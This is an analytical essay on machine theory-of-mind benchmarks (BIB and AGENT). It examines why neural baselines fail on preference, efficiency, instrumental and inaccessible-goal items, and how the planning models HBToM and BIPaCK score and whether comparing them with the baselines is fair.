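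The remedy for the multi-agent items is more varied demonstrations. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a method that needs expert demonstrations from several settings, so that cues that work in only some of them can be identified as unreliable. BIB's training set has many agents, but no episode in which two of them make different choices between the same objects. Adding such episodes would help diagnose why the baselines fail, although it would also introduce a combination of skills that BIB deliberately keeps out of training.

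## What do their higher scores on efficiency and instrumental items show?

The baselines do much better on BIB's other items than on preferences. Gandhi and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Task or subtest | Video-RNN | BC-RNN | BC-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path control (efficiency) | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Time control (efficiency) | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Irrational agent (efficiency) | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
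| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| No barrier (instrumental) | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Inconsequential barrier (instrumental) | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| Blocking barrier (instrumental) | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

A high score is evidence of understanding only if a simpler rule would have given different answers. Scores are highest on path control, time control and the no-barrier pairs, where a model can answer correctly just by predicting the shortest route to the object in view. They are much lower on the irrational-agent and blocking-barrier pairs, where that rule does not distinguish the two versions.

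### Predicting the shortest route

Behavioural cloning suits the path-control and time-control pairs because the background training includes thousands of efficient trips to a single object. A network that learns to predict the agent's next movement from these trips will learn to predict a step along a short route.

Suppose the barrier is gone and the object is directly to the agent's right. The model predicts a full step to the right, (1, 0). If the agent instead starts on its old detour by stepping straight up, (0, 1), the squared error averaged over the two coordinates is 1. That is at least 20 times the cloning models' average error on the background tasks, which was 0.05 or less. Because the scene has only one object, the model also doesn't have to split its prediction between two destinations.

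A model can answer these pairs from the test scene alone, and that scene looks much like the grids used in single-object training. The baselines therefore have to generalise much less on these two subtests than on the preference task.

The scores rule out the shortcuts of predicting a repeat of the old movements, which path control blocks, and rating longer trips as more surprising, which time control blocks. The offline reinforcement-learning baseline may rely on trip length, since Gandhi and colleagues report that it scored 90.3% on path control but only 45.1% on time control. It measures surprise by how improbable the agent's actions were. If it combines those probabilities over a whole trial, a longer trip could look less probable because it has more steps. The cloning models and Video-RNN score at least 99% on time control, so they don't depend on duration.

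Low scores on these items can also have causes unrelated to reasoning about agents. Video-RNN scores 98.5% on path control and 96.9% on time control with new shapes, but a version trained on the 3D videos scores only 66.3% and 75.4%. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a network trained on pixel error has trouble predicting movement in depth. The 3D scenes require the same reasoning about routes, so the drop probably comes from a visual difficulty.

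### Adjusting to an inefficient agent

In the irrational-agent pairs, both versions end with the same inefficient trip, so computing the shortest route doesn't help distinguish them. The model has to assign less surprise to the version in which the agent had already been taking detours for no reason.

Video-RNN scores 50.1%, so there is no sign that it makes this adjustment, and it scores 47.8% with new shapes. BC-RNN's 56.5% is about four standard errors above guessing on 1,000 pairs, so familiarization has some effect, but a small one. A model would get the same score if it reliably answered 13% of the pairs correctly and guessed the rest. For BC-MLP's 73.8%, that share would be about 48%.

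The eight trials contain enough information to do better, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Bayesian model, which estimates each agent's efficiency, gets 96.6%. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the baselines "over-generalized" efficiency to agents that had not shown it. That is a reasonable description of the two recurrent models. BC-MLP is harder to interpret, because its score could have at least three causes:

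- It may have detected that the agent takes needless detours and predicted another one.
- It may have responded to the barrier, which appears in the efficient agent's familiarization trials and is missing from the inefficient agent's.
- The unfamiliar behaviour may have weakened its prediction. If the model predicts half a step to the right instead of a full one, its error when the agent steps up falls from 1 to 0.625. It then gets the pair right while still predicting the direct route.

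No agent in the background training is inefficient, so the network has to process a kind of context embedding that was absent from its training. This can raise or lower its accuracy. Hein and Diepold's video transformer scored well below 50% on these pairs, and they think this was probably because unfamiliar inefficient agents made its predictions less certain, which raised its error. BC-MLP at least scored above 50%.

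A better test would keep the inefficient agent in both versions and compare an efficient trip with an inefficient one. Stojnić and colleagues ran this test with retrained baselines and found that the models did not predict that a previously inefficient agent would act efficiently. In an earlier preprint, they went further and described the models as surprised when such an agent took an efficient path. This seems to contradict the 2021 conclusion that the recurrent models predict that every agent will act efficiently.

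Both results can be true. Suppose that after efficient familiarization, a model's surprise is 0.1 for the direct path and 0.8 for the detour. After inefficient familiarization, it is 0.9 for the direct path and 0.8 for the detour. The 2021 test compares surprise at the detour after each kind of familiarization, which is 0.8 in both cases, so it shows no adjustment. The 2023 test compares the two paths after inefficient familiarization, and surprise is higher for the direct path (0.9) than for the detour (0.8). But the model hasn't learned to predict detours from the inefficient agent, because its surprise at the detour hasn't changed. Inefficient familiarization has only made it worse at predicting direct paths.

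The 2023 comparison also used the few videos made for infants, which included only two test scenes for this task, one with an obstacle and one without. Running both comparisons on the same trained models, with hundreds of scenes, would settle whether any baseline learns how efficient a particular agent is. So far there is decent evidence that BC-MLP's predictions depend on the agent's history, but little evidence about what the model extracts from it.

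### When only one object is within reach

In the inaccessible-goal pairs, where the agent always goes to the object it had not preferred, the nearer-object rule is right about 75% of the time. A model could score higher than that without representing the agent's preferences.

A model could learn that agents go to objects and that walls stop them, and give equal probability to every object within reach. When walls enclose the preferred object, only one destination remains, so the model predicts the trip correctly. When both objects are open, it predicts a blend of the two movements. The error formula for such blends gives an error of a quarter of the squared distance between the two movements where the routes separate. The open version therefore gets the higher surprise score. This model would get every pair right if nothing else caused large errors.

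Stojnić and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for their retrained video model, which also seemed to succeed on this task. They thought the model was unlikely to have understood the agent's goal, since it had failed the preference and multi-agent items. Hein and Diepold measured this kind of hedging in their own network by calculating the entropy of its prediction for the last frame of the test trial. Entropy is higher when a prediction is spread over more places. It averaged 1.47 when both objects were open and 1.10 when one was blocked.

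So the baselines' scores of 74% to 82% are not evidence that they attribute preferences, and a model that reliably accounted for walls could score higher. One likely reason for the shortfall is that no background task includes an object that the agent cannot reach. A network can learn from the training episodes to route an agent around a wall, but it never has to predict what happens when no route exists. This would also explain why Video-RNN often predicted that the agent would go to the enclosed object.

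Video-RNN's score on this task also fell from 74.0% to 61.7% with new shapes, and the 3D version scored 40.0%. The 12-point drop with new shapes is large for a score that was only 24 points above chance, although Gandhi and colleagues describe the effect of new shapes across the benchmark as slight. If the model had learned a general rule that agents can't pass through walls, the shape of the object behind the wall should have mattered less.

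The reinforcement-learning baseline's 42.8% on this task is not comparable with the other scores. According to a footnote in the paper, it comes from an older version of the task, in which object locations did not match between the expected and unexpected trials. Gandhi and colleagues predict that the model would score higher on the current version but still below the cloning models.

A control condition could distinguish hedging from having learned the preference. The agent would go to its preferred object in both versions, but walls would enclose the other object in only one. A model that had learned the preference would have low prediction error on both trips and should score near 50%, while one that divided its prediction among reachable objects would nearly always have higher error in the open version.

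### Straight to the object

On the instrumental items, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the baselines follow the rule "go straight to the object" without understanding what the key is for. This explains the two extremes. With no barrier, a trip to the key is correctly surprising under this rule, and all three models score about 99%. With a blocking barrier, the rule is wrong in both versions, so the model has no basis for choosing between them. In one of their examples, Video-RNN predicts that the agent will head for an object enclosed by the green barrier instead of fetching the key.

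The rule does not explain the scores for the inconsequential barrier. Going straight to the object is correct there too, so a model that always followed the rule should again score about 99%. The actual scores are 55.2%, 78.2% and 77.0%. A green barrier that blocks nothing changes the models' predictions, which suggests that a second rule is competing with the first: "if there is a green barrier, go to the key". The table shows what each rule would score if a model followed it perfectly, assuming that a green barrier appears in both versions of the blocking-barrier pairs:

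| Subtest | Go straight to the object | Go to the key if there is a green barrier | Go to the key only if the barrier blocks the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inconsequential barrier | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Blocking barrier | 50 | 50 | 100 |

BC-MLP's scores of 98.8%, 55.2% and 47.1% are close to what an even mixture of the first two rules would produce. BC-RNN's scores fit a mixture in which the first rule applies more often. No mixture of the two can score above chance on the blocking-barrier pairs, because neither rule depends on what the barrier surrounds.

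Video-RNN's 62.9% is the exception. If this subtest has about a third of the instrumental task's 1,000 pairs, the score is more than four standard errors above guessing, so the model has probably learned something that distinguishes the two versions. It might be a weak connection between the barrier's position and the agent's route, or a difference in the images unrelated to the key. The model still scores 59.7% with new shapes, so the effect doesn't depend much on familiar objects. A model that understood a quarter of the pairs and guessed the rest would score about 62.5%.

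The results from Stojnić and colleagues' retrained models also fit the idea of competing rules. The models' surprise was higher for a trip to the key than for a trip to the object when the green barrier was absent, but not when it was present and inconsequential. The infant version of the task has no blocking-barrier trials, so a model could have passed it completely by always predicting a trip to the object.

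### What the key training leaves open

The background episodes make both rules easy to learn, because the green barrier encloses the agent and never the object. Hein and Diepold add that the key is always right next to the agent in training, and that the barrier is always gone by the time the agent reaches its goal.

A network can therefore predict the training trials in two stages. While a green barrier is visible, the agent goes to the key beside it and then to the lock. Once the barrier has gone, the agent goes to the object. The no-barrier test trials resemble the second stage, which helps explain the scores of 99%. When the barrier is somewhere else on the grid, it is visible, as in the first stage, but the agent is free to move, as in the second. The training episodes never show whether the agent goes to the key because a barrier is present or because the barrier blocks it.

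The trip to the key also contributes little to the prediction error. Gandhi and colleagues point out that few training frames show the agent moving to the key or the lock, compared with those that show the barrier disappearing and the agent moving to the object. Only a seventh of the background episodes include a key. If a quarter of the frames in those episodes showed the agent on its way to the key or lock, those frames would make up less than 4% of the training examples. In the test episodes, the trip to the key is much longer and the answer depends on it.

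A model can answer an instrumental pair correctly without having learned the mechanism. Hein and Diepold examined the frames predicted by their video transformer, which got most of these pairs right. The frames often showed the green barrier disappearing towards the end of the trial although the agent had never put the key in the lock. In 47% of cases, the model placed the agent at least partly at the key on the first step, even though the key was usually far away. Both predictions match the timing of events in the training episodes. The model had learned when the barrier usually disappears, but not that the key removes it.

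## Does the same weakness appear on the AGENT benchmark?

Gandhi and colleagues tested their baselines on one set of videos with one training and evaluation split, so the failures might be peculiar to BIB. AGENT's designers also built a learned baseline and trained it repeatedly, leaving out different kinds of trial each time. It did well on the kinds of trial it had trained on and much worse on the others. Some of its errors closely resemble those of BIB's baselines.

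### What the animations show

AGENT consists of 8,400 short animations (IBM Research, 2021, *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021*). An agent moves through a simple 3D scene towards one of seven kinds of object. Walls, doors, ramps, platforms, chasms and bridges affect how hard the trip is. Shu and colleagues divide the animations into 3,360 trials, with 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. As in BIB, the training trials contain only expected outcomes. Trials average about two and a half videos, so a model sees far less of each agent than in BIB.

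The trials belong to four scenarios, which have 13 types between them:

| Type | Familiarization | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal preferences** | | |
| 1.1 | Both objects are equally hard to reach | Both are equally hard to reach |
| 1.2 | Both are equally hard to reach | The preferred object is easier to reach |
| 1.3 | The preferred object is harder to reach | Both are equally hard to reach |
| 1.4 | The preferred object is harder to reach | The preferred object is easier to reach |
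| **Action efficiency** | | |
| 2.1 | The agent gets past an obstacle | The obstacle is gone |
| 2.2 | Same | The obstacle is out of the way |
| 2.3 | Same | The obstacle is smaller |
| 2.4 | Same | The obstacle is of another kind, such as one with a door |
| 2.5 | Same | The obstacle is wider, and the old path would go through it |
| **Unobserved constraints** | | |
| 3.1 | The agent takes a curved path behind a screen | There is an obstacle behind the screen (expected) or nothing (surprising) |
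| 3.2 | Same | The obstacle explains the curved path (expected) or has an opening that makes it needless (surprising) |
| **Cost-reward trade-offs** | | |
| 4.1 | The agent shows how much effort it will make for each of two objects | Both are equally hard to reach |
| 4.2 | Same | The preferred object is easier to reach |

BIB has no counterpart to AGENT's last two scenarios. In the third, the observer must infer a hidden cause from an odd movement. The fourth follows an experiment with ten-month-olds, published by Liu and colleagues in 2017, in which the only evidence of an agent's preference was the effort it made. Gandhi and colleagues list multiple agents, unreachable goals, instrumental actions and irrational agents as features that BIB has and AGENT lacks. AGENT therefore can't test whether a model ties a preference to a particular individual, which is the hardest part of BIB's multi-agent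 items.

BIB tests generalisation with one fixed split, whereas Shu and colleagues use several for AGENT. They train on all types, on all but one type, on all but one scenario, on a single type and on a single scenario. Gandhi and colleagues regard the differences between training and test in these splits as relatively minor, so failing on them is stronger evidence that a network generalises poorly.

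### A network and a planner

The learned baseline, ToMnet-G, extends ToMnet. It receives each scene as a graph whose nodes represent the agent, the objects and the obstacles. A graph neural network encodes the scene at every step, updating each node with information from the others, and an LSTM processes the sequence of encodings. The model pools its summaries of the familiarization videos and combines them with the first state of the test video. It then predicts the agent's route one small displacement at a time, starting each prediction from the position it predicted last. The further the real agent deviates from this route, the higher the surprise rating.

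ToMnet-G's errors can accumulate from step to step, unlike those of BIB's cloning models. But its rating depends on where the agent ends up as well as on the moment when two routes separate, which is an advantage.

The second model is BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge. It rebuilds the scene in a physics engine and assumes that the agent picks the goal and route with the highest value of

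reward(goal) − cost(route)

The model doesn't know the rewards or costs in advance. It tries out many combinations, plans a route for each, and gives more weight to combinations whose routes resemble the familiarization videos. It also has to guess physical parameters that affect movement. For the test video, it plans new routes with the same weights and calculates

surprise = Σ P(parameters | familiarization) × distance(observed route, planned route)

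Suppose that after familiarization BIPaCK gives a probability of 0.9 to "prefers A" and 0.1 to "prefers B", and that the routes to A and B are 4 units apart on average. A trip to B then gets a surprise of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and a trip to A gets 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Because BIPaCK keeps the two routes separate, it never predicts a movement halfway between them, which BIB's cloning models can do.

The objective also explains why an agent shouldn't always choose the object it prefers. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, and the trips take 3 and 1 units of effort, the agent should go to A, because 7 is more than 5. If the trip to A took 6 units, the agent should go to B. This may be why none of AGENT's trial types makes the preferred object harder to reach at test, because the right answer would then depend on exactly how strong the preference was.

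### Accuracy when part of the training is missing

Shu and colleagues report these accuracies on the test set:

| Training set | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All trial types | 90% | 96% |
| All but the type tested | 65% | 94% |
| All but the scenario tested | 71% | 94% |

The human ratings used for comparison came from 300 adults on a sample of 240 trials. Individual ratings ordered about 91% of pairs correctly, and averaged ratings ordered all of them correctly. TechTalks' *Can AI learn to reason about the world like children?* (2021) takes 91% as the human score and describes BIPaCK as equal to people or better. BIPaCK does match or beat a single rater, who may misread a scene or stop paying attention, but it scores four points below the averaged ratings, which remove most such lapses.

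ToMnet-G appears to perform about as well as one person when its training set includes every type. Its score drops 25 points when the type under test is removed, even though related types from the same scenario remain. BIPaCK's score drops only two points, as expected, because its physics engine and planner are the same whatever the training set contains.

ToMnet-G did slightly better when trained without a whole scenario (71%) than without a single type (65%). The gap is only about two standard errors on 480 pairs, so it may be chance. If it is real, a plausible explanation is that the other types in a scenario can teach the network a rule that is wrong for the missing type, and the network has less opportunity to learn that rule when the whole scenario is missing.

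### The easier object and the straighter path

Even with all types in training, ToMnet-G scored only 57% on preference type 1.1, compared with 100% on type 1.2. The familiarization gives the same kind of evidence in both types, but the test scenes differ. In type 1.2, the preferred object is also easier to reach, so a model can answer correctly by predicting the easier trip. In type 1.1, both objects are equally easy to reach, so the model has to use the agent's earlier choice. If the test pairs are spread evenly over the 13 types, each type has about 37 pairs, and 57% is well within the range expected from guessing.

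This is very close to the nearer-object rule that BIB's recurrent models seem to follow, and it has a similar origin. In AGENT's training trials with two objects, the preferred one is either easier to reach or just as easy, so choosing the easier object is never wrong. A model that followed this effort-based rule perfectly would score 100% on types 1.2 and 1.4 and 50% on types 1.1 and 1.3, or 75% on the preference scenario as a whole. Anyone using AGENT to study preferences should therefore look at types 1.1 and 1.3 separately.

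This result is worse for the network than anything on BIB in that ToMnet-G had already trained on this type of trial. However, it would have seen only about 150 examples of that type if the training set was split evenly, which makes the result less damning. TechTalks reports that Shu and colleagues deliberately kept the dataset small so that a network couldn't pass by learning regularities from a huge number of examples. They don't expect training from scratch on AGENT alone to work, and recommend built-in knowledge or additional data.

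The most extreme result is on efficiency type 2.5, where ToMnet-G got 5% of pairs right when Shu and colleagues left that type out of training. Guessing would almost never produce so low a score, so the network must have consistently rated the implausible behaviour as more likely.

In the other four efficiency types, the obstacle disappears, moves, shrinks or gains an opening, and the expected path is more direct than the familiar one. A network can learn from these types that agents move in nearly straight lines, without learning that obstacles are what make them deviate. In type 2.5, the obstacle is wider than before, so the expected path is a longer detour. The surprising video repeats the old path, which now passes through the obstacle. A model that favours straighter paths will choose this impossible path as the expected one. Mao and colleagues describe type 2.5 as a check on that shortcut.

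BC-MLP's 26.3% on BIB's preference items was also far below chance, but there the model expected the agent to return to an old place. The two models relied on different cues, though in both cases familiarization or training made a cue look reliable and the test then reversed it.

### What the comparison rules out

Both models received the true positions and identities of everything in the scene, so poor vision can't explain ToMnet-G's errors. Even with this information, ToMnet-G still relied on which trip was easier and which path was straighter. BIB's baselines had to work from images, so their errors could have come from failing to recognise the objects or from failing to reason about the agent.

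BIPaCK's score is less impressive, though, because the model is given the true states. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that it needs an accurate 3D reconstruction and a built-in model of physics, neither of which is guaranteed in real scenes. It also assumes that agents weigh reward against cost, as AGENT's agents do, with higher obstacles taking more effort to jump or climb. BIPaCK scores 94% to 96%, so this account of agents is enough to answer the items when it is supplied, but BIPaCK doesn't address how a machine might acquire it.

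IBM Research draws a stronger conclusion, that to pass at human levels a model must have built-in representations of how agents plan or acquire them. Two models can't establish this, because the planner that succeeded and the network that did not, which was trained on fewer than 2,000 trials, differ in nearly every other way as well as in planning. A network with more data or a different output might do better without anything like a planner, as the video transformer did on BIB's preference items.

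### Agents that cannot see everything

AGENT's original agents always see the whole scene. *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference of Preference, Knowledge, and Perceptual Access* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2024) added trials in which barriers sometimes block the agent's view. In one type, the agent sees both objects before choosing. In another, a barrier hides one object from the agent throughout familiarization, so its choice is weak evidence of what it prefers. In the third, the agent sees both objects before barriers hide one of them, so it still knows the hidden object is there. The agent can see both objects in every test video.

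The researchers had 84 adults rate 48 trials and measured the surprise margin, which is the rating of the surprising video minus that of the expected one. People's margins were smaller when the agent had known of only one object, as expected if they took its ignorance into account. ToMnet-G, which Chen and colleagues trained on 360 of the new trials, showed no such reduction. It put 10 of 24 pairs (41.7%) in the wrong order, which is not clearly better than guessing with so few pairs.

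A new planning model, POPKI, also infers what the agent has seen and what it knows. The correlation between its margins and people's was 0.85, compared with 0.38 for ToMnet-G. Like BIPaCK, it works from true object annotations, and the researchers set one of its parameters by hand to fit the data.

The 0.85 correlation is also less informative about degrees of surprise than it seems, because Chen and colleagues standardised POPKI's scores within each pair. This puts the two scores one standard deviation above and below their mean, so the margin is 2 whether the original scores were far apart or almost equal. POPKI's margins were about 2 in both types where the agent knew of both objects. The correlation is decent evidence that the model separates those types from the one where the agent knew of only one object, but weak evidence that it matches how surprised people are within each type.

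## How does a model with built-in planning score, and is the comparison fair?

On AGENT, the model with a built-in planner stayed accurate on types of trial it hadn't been trained on, unlike the neural network. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied the planning approach to BIB with a model called HBToM ("hierarchically Bayesian theory of mind"). It scores between 94.9% and 99.7% on every task and subtest, including the preference and multi-agent items on which BIB's baselines never scored clearly above chance. But its designers built in a lot that the baselines had to learn, so the scores alone don't show that planning is the better method.

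### How HBToM models an agent

HBToM contains a small theory of how an agent produces a trial. Some of its quantities describe traits of the agent that persist across trials, and others apply only to the current trial. "Hierarchical" refers to these two levels.

One lasting trait is the agent's preference, a list of probabilities θ with one entry for each object. HBToM gives θ a flat Dirichlet prior, so every possible list starts out equally likely. The other trait is efficiency, a single number β. It has an inverse-gamma prior that mildly favours efficient agents, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow only five values between 0.2 and 0.8 to keep the calculation short.

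In each trial, the agent picks a goal object according to the probabilities in θ. If walls enclose an object, a step called FEASIBILIZE removes it and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

HBToM then calculates the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with each possible move. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step √2. The program finds these routes with A* search, which first explores the squares where the distance travelled so far plus an optimistic estimate of the remaining distance is lowest. The estimate can be the straight-line distance to the goal. Q(s, a) is minus the length of the shortest route that begins with action a in state s. To save time, the program calculates Q only for the squares the agent visits and their neighbours.

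Real agents don't always take the cheapest route, so HBToM uses the Boltzmann formula, which makes cheaper actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the agent. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes more likely.

Suppose the goal is five squares to the right on an open grid and the agent can make any of eight moves. Stepping right gives a total cost of 5, and stepping left gives 7. With β at 0.8, the formula assigns a probability of 32% to stepping right and 7% to stepping left. With β at 0.2, the probabilities are 17% and 11%. One step is therefore weak evidence about efficiency, but five steps straight to the goal are about 30 times as likely at 0.8 as at 0.2.

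To infer the traits from behaviour, HBToM applies Bayes' rule to every combination of goal and efficiency:

P(goal, β | steps) ∝ P(goal) × P(β) × Π P(step | state, goal, β)

The Π means the program multiplies the probabilities of all the observed steps. There are only a few objects and five efficiency values, so the program can try every combination. Its conclusions after one trial become the prior for the same agent's next trial, and trials with other agents don't affect them.

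The goal probabilities can change quickly. For example, an efficient agent that has always gone to A might start with A five squares to its right and B five squares above it. If the agent heads straight up, B becomes the more likely goal after two steps and has a probability of about 95% after four.

### The preference example in numbers

One of HBToM's three surprise measures is how far the test trial shifts the goal probabilities. Total variation, the distance it uses, is half the sum of the absolute changes. With two objects, this is the size of the change in the probability of A.

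Starting from a flat prior over two objects, the probability of the next choice is

P(next choice is A) = (choices of A + 1) / (all choices + 2)

After eight choices of A, this gives (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 9/10. A new agent has made no choices, so the same formula gives 1/2. The table shows the shift in each kind of test trial, assuming that the trip leaves no doubt about which object the agent wanted:

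| Test trial | P(A) at the start | P(A) at the end | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent goes to A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Familiar agent goes to B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| New agent goes to A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New agent goes to B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Familiar agent goes to B, with A enclosed by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the preference pair, HBToM correctly gives the trip to B the higher surprise score (0.9 against 0.1). In the multi-agent pairs, the new agent's trip scores higher when both agents go to A (0.5 against 0.1), and the familiar agent's trip scores higher when both go to B (0.9 against 0.5). Both results match the benchmark's answers. The new agent's two choices also get the same score, so HBToM favours neither, though pairwise accuracy can't show this.

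The last row covers the inaccessible-goal pair. When A is enclosed, FEASIBILIZE gives B a probability of 1 before the agent moves, so the trip to B doesn't change the probabilities. When both objects are accessible, the same trip shifts them by 0.9.

In practice, the scores are less clear-cut. HBToM infers the earlier goals from movements and never assigns them complete certainty. It also scores each trial by the largest shift at any point, so a trip to A that starts toward B can score above 0.1.

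These rankings barely depend on the strength of the prior. If the formula added 4 to each count instead of 1, the probability of A would be 12/16, and the shifts would be 0.25 for the familiar agent's trip to A, 0.75 for its trip to B, and still 0.5 for the new agent. The order also stays the same after a single familiarization trial, when the original formula gives A a probability of 2/3.

HBToM makes a much more important assumption, which is that goals are objects. The familiarization trials in the preference task fit a preferred place about as well as a preferred object, and BC-MLP seems to have learned the place. HBToM can't make this mistake because its theory doesn't include places as goals.

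A simple extension shows how much this matters. Let π be the prior probability that the agent's goals are objects, and 1 − π the probability that they are places. The eight trials leave π roughly unchanged because they fit both ideas. When A and B switch places, the object idea gives the trip to A a probability of 0.9 and the place idea gives it 0.1, so

P(trip to A) = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

This is above one half only if π is above one half. HBToM in effect sets π to 1, so the preference score tests whether the program applies this assumption correctly rather than whether a model can arrive at it.

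### Combining three kinds of surprise

The second measure is the largest shift in the probabilities of the five efficiency values. It is mostly what separates the two versions in the irrational-agent pairs, since both show the same inefficient trip to the only object. The trip shifts probability from high to low efficiency if the agent was efficient before, but changes the probabilities much less if the agent had already been taking needless detours.

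HBToM treats inefficiency as random noise, but BIB's irrational agents repeatedly take smooth detours. After observing one of these agents, the model predicts wandering in general rather than another detour. It still ranks the pair correctly because the benchmark only requires a lower surprise score for this agent than for the efficient one.

The third measure is meant for behaviour that no combination of goal and efficiency explains well. It compares the probability of each observation, given everything before it, with the probability of the first observation in the trial:

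max over t of log [P(o₀) / P(oₜ | o₀, …, oₜ₋₁)]

The model then uses logistic regression to turn each measure x into a plausibility between 0 and 1, and multiplies the three results. A low plausibility for any one measure makes the whole trial implausible.

There is an error in how the paper prints this step. The formula is 1/(1 + exp(wx + b)), and the coefficients for the goal measure are w = −11.81 and b = 5.96. Put together, they give a shift of 0.1 a plausibility of 0.008 and a shift of 0.9 a plausibility of 0.991, so a more surprising trial would count as more plausible. The coefficients for the other two measures have the same problem. A model that worked this way would get most pairs wrong, so the program presumably used the usual form, with a minus sign in the exponent:

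f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b)))

Plausibility now falls as surprise rises. It is 0.99 for a shift of 0.1, 0.51 for a shift of 0.5 and 0.009 for a shift of 0.9, so the new agent's choice scores almost exactly halfway between implausible and plausible.

When only one measure differs between the two versions of a pair, the logistic step can't affect the answer, because it preserves the order of the scores. It can affect the answer when two measures favour different versions, as happens in the multi-agent task. HBToM has no information about a new agent's efficiency, so the agent's movements change the efficiency probabilities as well as the goal probabilities.

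Suppose both agents go to B and the new agent's efficiency shift is 0.45, while the familiar agent's is close to zero. Adding the goal and efficiency shifts gives 0.95 for the new agent and 0.9 for the familiar one, which is the wrong order. With the tuned coefficients, the product of the goal and efficiency plausibilities is about 0.43 for the new agent and 0.009 for the familiar one, which is the right order by a wide margin. But taking the larger of each agent's two shifts also gives the right order, with 0.5 for the new agent and 0.9 for the familiar one, and requires no tuning.

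### The scores

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report these pairwise accuracies, in percent:

| Task or subtest | HBToM |
|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 |
| Instrumental action, average | 98.5 |
| No barrier | 98.8 |
| Inconsequential barrier | 97.0 |
| Blocking barrier | 99.7 |
| Efficient action, average | 96.0 |
| Path control | 94.9 |
| Time control | 97.2 |
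| Irrational agent | 96.6 |

On 1,000 preference pairs, 99.7% means about three mistakes. HBToM used none of BIB's 28,000 background episodes to get there.

The planning model scores lowest on path control, where Video-RNN does better, at 99.2%. All three baselines also do better than the planning model on time control, at 99% or more. Both subtests suit a network that has learned to predict short routes.

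Two features of HBToM might explain this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it loses precision by converting BIB's continuous movement into steps on a grid, which could hide a slight detour. The cap on efficiency could also contribute. Even at the highest value of β, the agent in the earlier example takes the best step only a third of the time, so wandering is always fairly probable under HBToM and a small detour won't count as very surprising. The paper doesn't analyse the errors, so neither explanation has been checked.

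### What HBToM starts with

BC-MLP has to find the agent, objects and walls in an image, while HBToM reads them from BIB's scene description files, where every item is already labelled. These files contain no noise, so HBToM always has the correct state, action and agent.

The designers also wrote the rules of the grid in PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Under these rules, the agent can move to a neighbouring square unless something is in the way, it can pick up things next to it, and a key opens a lock. Before the model sees a trial, the program smooths zigzag paths into diagonals and removes the frames in which a green barrier fades.

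The instrumental items show how much built-in planning contributes. If a green barrier blocks the object, the shortest plan goes through the key and the lock, so moving towards the key is efficient. If the barrier blocks nothing, the shortest plan goes straight to the object, and moving towards the key is a detour. HBToM can therefore treat instrumental action as another efficiency problem. The baselines had to learn what the key does from episodes where the barrier surrounds the agent, then apply it when the barrier surrounds the object. HBToM uses the same rule in both cases, so it faces no such gap between training and evaluation. Its 99.7% on the blocking barrier confirms that a planner can use the rule, but doesn't show how a model could learn it.

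To tune the model, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated 220 synthetic episodes similar to BIB's evaluation episodes and fitted the logistic coefficients for the goal and efficiency measures to them. They didn't use the background training episodes because these include no implausible examples. They set the coefficients for the third measure by hand to allow for outliers, since the synthetic episodes might not match the test. The paper doesn't report which episodes guided that choice.

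Bortoletto and colleagues don't compare their own network, IRENE, with HBToM. Their reasons are that HBToM makes strong assumptions, uses its own definition of how expected a trial is, and relies on classifiers trained on data resembling the evaluation set. They don't object to its use of the scene files, which IRENE also reads.

*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) points out that researchers have usually designed Bayesian models of theory of mind for particular scenarios, and have often fitted the parameters to human ratings of those scenarios. They have paid little attention to how well the models work in a different situation with the same parameters. HBToM is less open to this criticism than most such models, because it uses one set of parameters for all five tasks and its designers did not fit them to human ratings. But the five tasks share one small world, and a program generated their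 agents using much the same rule that HBToM assumes, which is that an agent prefers an object and takes a short route to it.

### How good are the replies?

Gandhi and colleagues let designers build prior knowledge into a model, and they publish the scene files alongside the videos. A designer may therefore build in the assumption that agents want objects, or that walls stop them.

This answers the complaint about strong assumptions well, but it is a weaker defence of the tuning. According to the first draft of the BIB paper, any extra training data should differ in kind from the evaluation episodes, but HBToM's synthetic episodes are designed to resemble them. They also include implausible behaviour, which BIB's training set excludes by design.

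The rules were looser in the DARPA programme that funded both BIB and HBToM. The evaluation team supplied a scene generator that could produce only plausible scenes, but let the competing teams train on any data they chose (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*). By that standard, it was acceptable for a team to write its own implausible episodes.

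HBToM could have learned little from the tuning in any case. Its classifier has only six coefficients, three weights and three offsets, and the designers set two of them by hand. That is too few to store the answers to thousands of pairs. The coefficients only determine how one kind of surprise is weighed against another, and in the preference and inaccessible-goal examples the goal measure alone gives the right order. The tuning does depart from BIB's training rule, but it probably explains little of HBToM's lead over the best baseline on those items (about 51 points for preference and 18 for inaccessible goals), and the built-in theory explains much more.

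BIB's baselines also benefited from test results, since Gandhi and colleagues chose to score them by their largest error after finding that this gave higher accuracy than the alternatives. Choosing among a few scoring rules is a much smaller help than being given the rules of the world, but it means that neither side's evaluation was completely blind.

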